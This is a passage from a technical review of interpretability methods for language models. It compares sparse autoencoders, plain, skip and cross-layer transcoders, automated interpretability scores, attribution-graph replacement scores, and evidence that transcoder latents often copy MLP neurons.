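More generally, these scores may not measure anything about what a language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the residual streams of ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on those of copies with random weights. The random copies can't have learned any concepts, but their SAE latents often scored about as well on fuzzing as those from the trained models, especially in the larger models. In Pythia-6.9B the scores overlapped at many layers, while in Pythia-70M the random copies did noticeably worse.

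The scores carried some information, since they fell to around chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. But when token vectors are consistent, even a random network passes on information about which token it is processing, so an SAE can learn a latent for, say, the word "river". Such a latent is very easy to explain and requires no learned computation. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

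The comparison between SAEs and transcoders avoids the most direct version of this problem. Both networks learn from the same trained language model, so a difference in their scores can't come from one model being trained and the other random. Heap and colleagues' result is about whether a high score proves that a latent reflects learned computation. Paulo and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that a higher score means the latent is easier to explain.

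It is still unclear why transcoder latents are easier to explain. They might represent sophisticated concepts more cleanly, or more of them might just detect single words. Dunefsky and colleagues rated few transcoder latents as context-free, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. Measuring how many distinct tokens activate each latent, as Heap and colleagues did, would be an easy way to settle the question for the 2025 networks.

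Random negative examples make simple explanations look better than they should. The 50 passages without activity are chosen at random, so they seldom contain the word that the latent responds to. Quirke and colleagues found a latent with perfect fuzzing and detection scores whose explanation was about the verb "search". But the latent was inactive on several other uses of "search" and related words in the same passages. Negative examples chosen to resemble the active passages might have revealed this. The easy negatives raise scores for both SAEs and transcoders, but nobody knows whether they raise them equally.

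### Rare and frequent latents

An average over 500 latents counts a latent that is active on one token in a million as much as one that is active on one token in ten. The frequent latent matters much more to someone trying to understand what the network does on an ordinary passage.

Quirke and colleagues show that weighting latents by how often they are active can change which transcoder ranks as more interpretable. They compared ordinary skip transcoders with binary ones, in which each latent is either on or off. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary version matched or beat the ordinary version on fuzzing when every latent counted equally, but it was often worse when they weighted latents by frequency. The binary version had some extremely frequent latents, including one active on more than half of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret.

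Weighting doesn't always have this effect. In a single training run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version led by 0.880 to 0.779 without weights and by 0.801 to 0.658 with them. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's positive answers are right with how many active examples it finds.)

The averages in the 2025 paper are unweighted, so the same concern applies. The paper's plots of how often latents are active are somewhat reassuring, because they show that plain and skip transcoders have fewer very frequent latents than SAEs and more rare ones. If very frequent latents are harder to interpret, as they were in the binary networks, weighting would probably lower the SAEs' average more. The transcoders might then keep or even widen their lead, but this is a prediction from the plots, not a measured result.

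### A test against known neurons

All of these scores depend on a language model's ability to write and apply explanations. The comparison in *Sparse Transformer* does not, because each MLP output in the model it studies is a sum of known vectors. The MLPs keep only the 8 most active of their 8,192 neurons on each token. These neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Explanations of them predicted their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

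The known vectors provide a ground truth that most language models lack. The researchers trained an SAE and a plain transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. For each neuron's true output vector, they found the decoder vector in each network with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged those similarities for each network. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

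The transcoder scored a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vectors, and the SAE scored 0.465. The closest match among 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance. The transcoder was much closer to the true vectors but still far from perfect, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

With 8 active latents, the transcoder has exactly the same form as the MLP it imitates, which could give it an advantage in this test. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 4 and 16 active latents, and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, training three networks of each kind in each setting. The transcoder's similarity to the true vectors was at least 1.5 times the SAE's every time. With 4 active latents, for instance, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the SAE 0.378.

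These checks answer only part of the objection. Even with a different number of active latents, each neuron in this MLP responds to one direction in the input, which is what a transcoder's encoder is built to detect. The SAE has to infer which neurons were active from their summed output. Its decoder could in principle hold all the correct vectors, but a single linear layer may be unable to separate 8,192 overlapping directions in 256 dimensions. The transcoder may therefore succeed here too partly because its encoder reads the MLP's input. In this case that is a real advantage, because the MLP's own neurons read the same input.

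The result supports the idea that transcoders find the parts an MLP uses, which is a stronger property than having latents that are easy to describe. But the model has only five layers and was trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by a language model. Many of its neurons respond to story elements such as loud noises or the moral at the end, and the researchers note that it is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. They didn't test skip transcoders. Ordinary MLPs also have many neurons active at once and no agreed list of true features, so nobody can run the same check on Llama or Gemma.

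## Does lower error make a skip transcoder a better replacement for the MLP?

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose expected skip transcoders to reconstruct circuits better than plain transcoders because their error is lower. That is reasonable, since a circuit built from a transcoder's latents lacks whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, but they didn't test it in their 2025 paper. Later work suggests that lower error often doesn't produce a better circuit.

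### Attribution graphs and the replacement score

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended Dunefsky and colleagues' method into the attribution graph, which shows how a language model produced its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents active on them, the possible next tokens, and reconstruction errors. Each error node is the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and token position. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, with attention patterns held fixed.

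Nothing leads into an error node, so a researcher who traces the computation back from the prediction and reaches one can go no further.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. Researchers calculate it by taking the absolute value of every edge, scaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and following the influence backwards. Suppose a prediction gets 60% of its influence from latent A, 30% from latent B and 10% from an error node. If all of A's influence and two thirds of B's come from tokens, the score is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

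When more latents are active, influence can bypass the reconstruction errors through more paths, so replacement scores are comparable only at similar sparsity. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), one of four designs had the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. It had 452 active latents per token, whereas the design with the highest score had 360.

### Lower error, lower score

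In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including Shabalin and Paulo, published a comparison of transcoder designs on the Neuronpedia website. They trained each design on GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens and calculated replacement scores on 260 prompts.

They hoped that skip connections would be a smaller substitute for a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Cross-layer transcoders generally had the best replacement scores, but they need a separate decoder for every pair of layers they connect, which means 78 decoders instead of 12 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. A skip connection produces a similar effect with far fewer weights, because an earlier latent's contribution passes through a later layer's skip matrix as if the latent had another decoder there.

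The skip connection lowered reconstruction error at equal sparsity, but replacement scores were generally worse with it, except when very few latents were active. Within each design, versions with lower error usually scored higher, but at the same error, versions with a skip connection scored lower than those without one.

On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders also scored lower at equal error. On this model, however, the skip connection reduced error enough to give them a net advantage over plain transcoders, though a smaller one than cross-layer transcoders had.

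Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues believe that the skip path passes on errors from earlier layers. The input to an MLP can be written as $x = s + e$, where $s$ is what the tokens and earlier latents contributed to the residual stream and $e$ is the accumulated error of earlier transcoders. The skip path then contributes

$$W_{\text{skip}}\,x = W_{\text{skip}}\,s + W_{\text{skip}}\,e.$$

A skip transcoder's sparse features and its linear skip connection can both lower the reconstruction error by helping match the MLP's output. Only the features count toward the replacement score, because the skip connection's contribution traces back to error nodes.

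This can reverse the ranking. Suppose an MLP output has a size of 10 units, and a plain transcoder's latents supply 7 of them, leaving an error of 3. A skip transcoder's latents supply 5 and its skip path supplies 4, leaving an error of 1. If the latents respond only to tokens, but 3 of the skip path's 4 units come from earlier errors, then 6 of the 10 units trace back to tokens, compared with 7 for the plain transcoder.

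In practice, latents pass on some error too. But each latent reads a single direction of the stream and contributes only when active, while the skip matrix reads the whole stream at every token. This difference makes the explanation plausible, although the study doesn't test it directly. The explanation also suggests that training matters, since better-trained transcoders would leave smaller errors for the skip path to pass on, and the 2025 paper used 80 times as many training tokens as this study.

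The same study contains one case where a skip connection helped on GPT-2. It involved a variant of the cross-layer transcoder that needs less compute, in which a latent's activity accumulates from layer to layer and each layer has only one decoder. Without a skip connection, this variant performed about as well as ordinary transcoders. Adding one raised its performance to about that of full cross-layer transcoders. The researchers were still investigating why.

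They also found that training transcoders to better preserve the model's predictions could lower the replacement score. They fine-tuned GPT-2 skip transcoders to do this when replacing all the model's MLPs at once. The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance barely changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

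### More favourable results from Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion about skip connections in *Gemma Scope 2*. Google DeepMind released this collection in December 2025. It includes transcoders with and without a skip for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The report credits the skip design to Dunefsky and colleagues, but their transcoder has no skip path.

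The skip connections lowered the unexplained variance at equal sparsity in both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues then built attribution graphs for the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which requires completing an acronym. With a skip connection, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the total influence on the prediction.

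This result doesn't contradict the one from GPT-2, because the two studies measured different things:

| | Neuronpedia study | *Gemma Scope 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of influence that traces back to tokens | Number of latents needed to reach a given share of influence |
| Models with graph results | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
| Prompts | 260 on GPT-2 small | 1 |
| Effect of the skip | Generally worse on GPT-2 small, better on balance on Llama | Better |

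A skip path could take over linear computation that many minor latents would otherwise do, leaving the remaining influence concentrated in fewer latents. The graph would then be simpler to read even if more of its influence came from errors. The models may matter too. Gemma 3 1B is closer in size to Llama 3.2 1B than to GPT-2 small and, like Llama but unlike GPT-2, has gated MLPs. The skip connection also helped on balance on Llama.

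However, one prompt is very little evidence. McDougall and colleagues argue that skip connections make attributions cleaner because the skip path carries forward the linear effects of earlier latents, leaving the decoder to represent what is new or nonlinear. If the path also carries earlier errors forward, it has a drawback that their graph comparison may not capture. Calculating replacement scores for both versions of the Gemma transcoders on a few hundred prompts would be a much better test.

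### Are transcoders better than the MLP's own neurons?

A transcoder with a high replacement score may still compute its output differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues check for this by changing latents' activations and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski raised the more basic doubt that many transcoder latents may just be copies of the MLP's neurons.

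They examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the second half of each model's layers, neuron features made up between 14 and 59% of active latents, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Neuron features were a much smaller share of all latents, but they were active far more often than the others.

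Shabalin and Piotrowski do not identify any of the 13 as a skip transcoder. Six come from Gemma Scope 2, which offers transcoders with and without skip connections, and the paper doesn't specify which it used. Its formula for how a transcoder responds to small input changes has no skip term, which suggests that it used plain ones. But the paper also tests a separate skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, two thirds of the way through the model. Neuron features accounted for 55% of that transcoder's latent activity, using a looser threshold of 0.6, so a skip connection evidently doesn't prevent latents from copying neurons.

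If so many latents are copies, the original neurons might do the same job. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with their pruned MLPs, which keep only the most active neurons and add a trained linear correction. Models with pruned MLPs made predictions closer to the original model's than models with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output better than neurons with this correction alone. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because they trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to match the MLP's output.

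A second test avoids this problem because it uses the neurons without any correction. It compares how the MLP and its replacement respond to small changes in the input. A score of 1 means the responses have the same pattern. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all its other latents together scored about 0.05. In late layers, the pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the six Gemma transcoders in this test.

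Low rank cannot explain that gap, because at equal sparsity, pruned neurons have the same rank limit as a plain transcoder's latents. The neurons use better directions. A skip connection might improve a transcoder's score by supplying linear behaviour that the MLP shows on all inputs, but this experiment didn't measure that.

Repeated training also casts doubt on the remaining latents. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two TopK transcoders from different random starting points, each with about 256,000 latents, only 20,400 latents had a close match in the other network, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. With JumpReLU, however, about 67,000 latents recurred and most were not neuron features, so the other latents can't yet all be dismissed as accidents of training.

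Transcoders represented very specific concepts better than neurons did. The researchers tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they chose the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text on which each was most active. That text contained the pair for 75.6% of the chosen latents and for none of the neurons. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure for an ordinary TopK transcoder was 2.6%, so this advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

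On broader classification tasks, neurons beat even the skip transcoders. The best single neuron was more accurate than the best single skip transcoder latent on 87 of 113 tasks for Gemma 2 2B and 83 for Llama 3.2 1B, while the latent was more accurate on only 8 and 6. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

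### Linear maps that switch on and off

A skip transcoder applies the same linear map to every token. Anthropic's sparse mixtures of linear transforms, the higher-rank design that Lindsey and colleagues tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, have many linear maps and use only a few on each token:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t\,x.$$

The vector $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when map $t$ is active, and the activation function $\phi$ sets its strength. One map, for example, was active on Spanish text. The product $U_t V_t$ is a matrix of limited rank. Because different maps are active on different tokens, the network can represent large changes in the MLP's linear behaviour, which a skip transcoder can represent only through its latents.

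In tests on an 18-layer model, the mixtures matched the MLP's response to small input changes more closely than the transcoders did, and larger transcoders seemed to match it less well than smaller ones. Lindsey and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between the mixtures and skip transcoders.

The mixtures are harder to interpret in one respect. Researchers can label when a map is active much as they would label a latent, but it is difficult to say what the map does because it has no single output direction. In attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues therefore use other features as nodes and label the edges with the maps that connect them. Some of these labels are informative, but many edges pass through maps that are active on words like "is". Other labels are redundant, such as a "France" map on the edge between a "France" feature and a "Paris" feature.

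### Replacing latents with their explanations

If people fully understood a transcoder's latents, their written explanations should be enough to run it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with a skip transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia-160M.

The researchers used a language model to write an explanation of each of the 32,768 latents. For each passage, Llama 3 8B used each explanation to predict how active the latent would be on the last token. They rescaled the predictions so that each latent's overall pattern of activity was realistic, kept the 32 highest and passed them to the transcoder's decoder. Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

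The model's loss rose about as much as if the researchers had replaced the MLP's output with zeros. Predicting that every latent was inactive, without using the explanations, would have worked almost as well. Without the rescaling, the result was much worse.

The main problem was false positives. On average, Llama recognised only about 80% of inactive latents as inactive. With 32,768 latents, a 20% error rate means about 6,500 false positives on every token, compared with 32 latents that are active. Even 99% accuracy would produce more than 300 false positives. Automated interpretability scores make this problem easy to miss because they are calculated from equal numbers of active and inactive passages for each explanation, so 80% accuracy seems good.

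Paulo and Belrose got similar results with an SAE on the residual stream, so the failure isn't specific to transcoders. They suggest making explanations more precise by contrasting very similar latents. That would still leave part of a skip transcoder's computation unexplained. The experiment replaced only the encoder, so even perfect explanations of the latents would not have covered the skip matrix.
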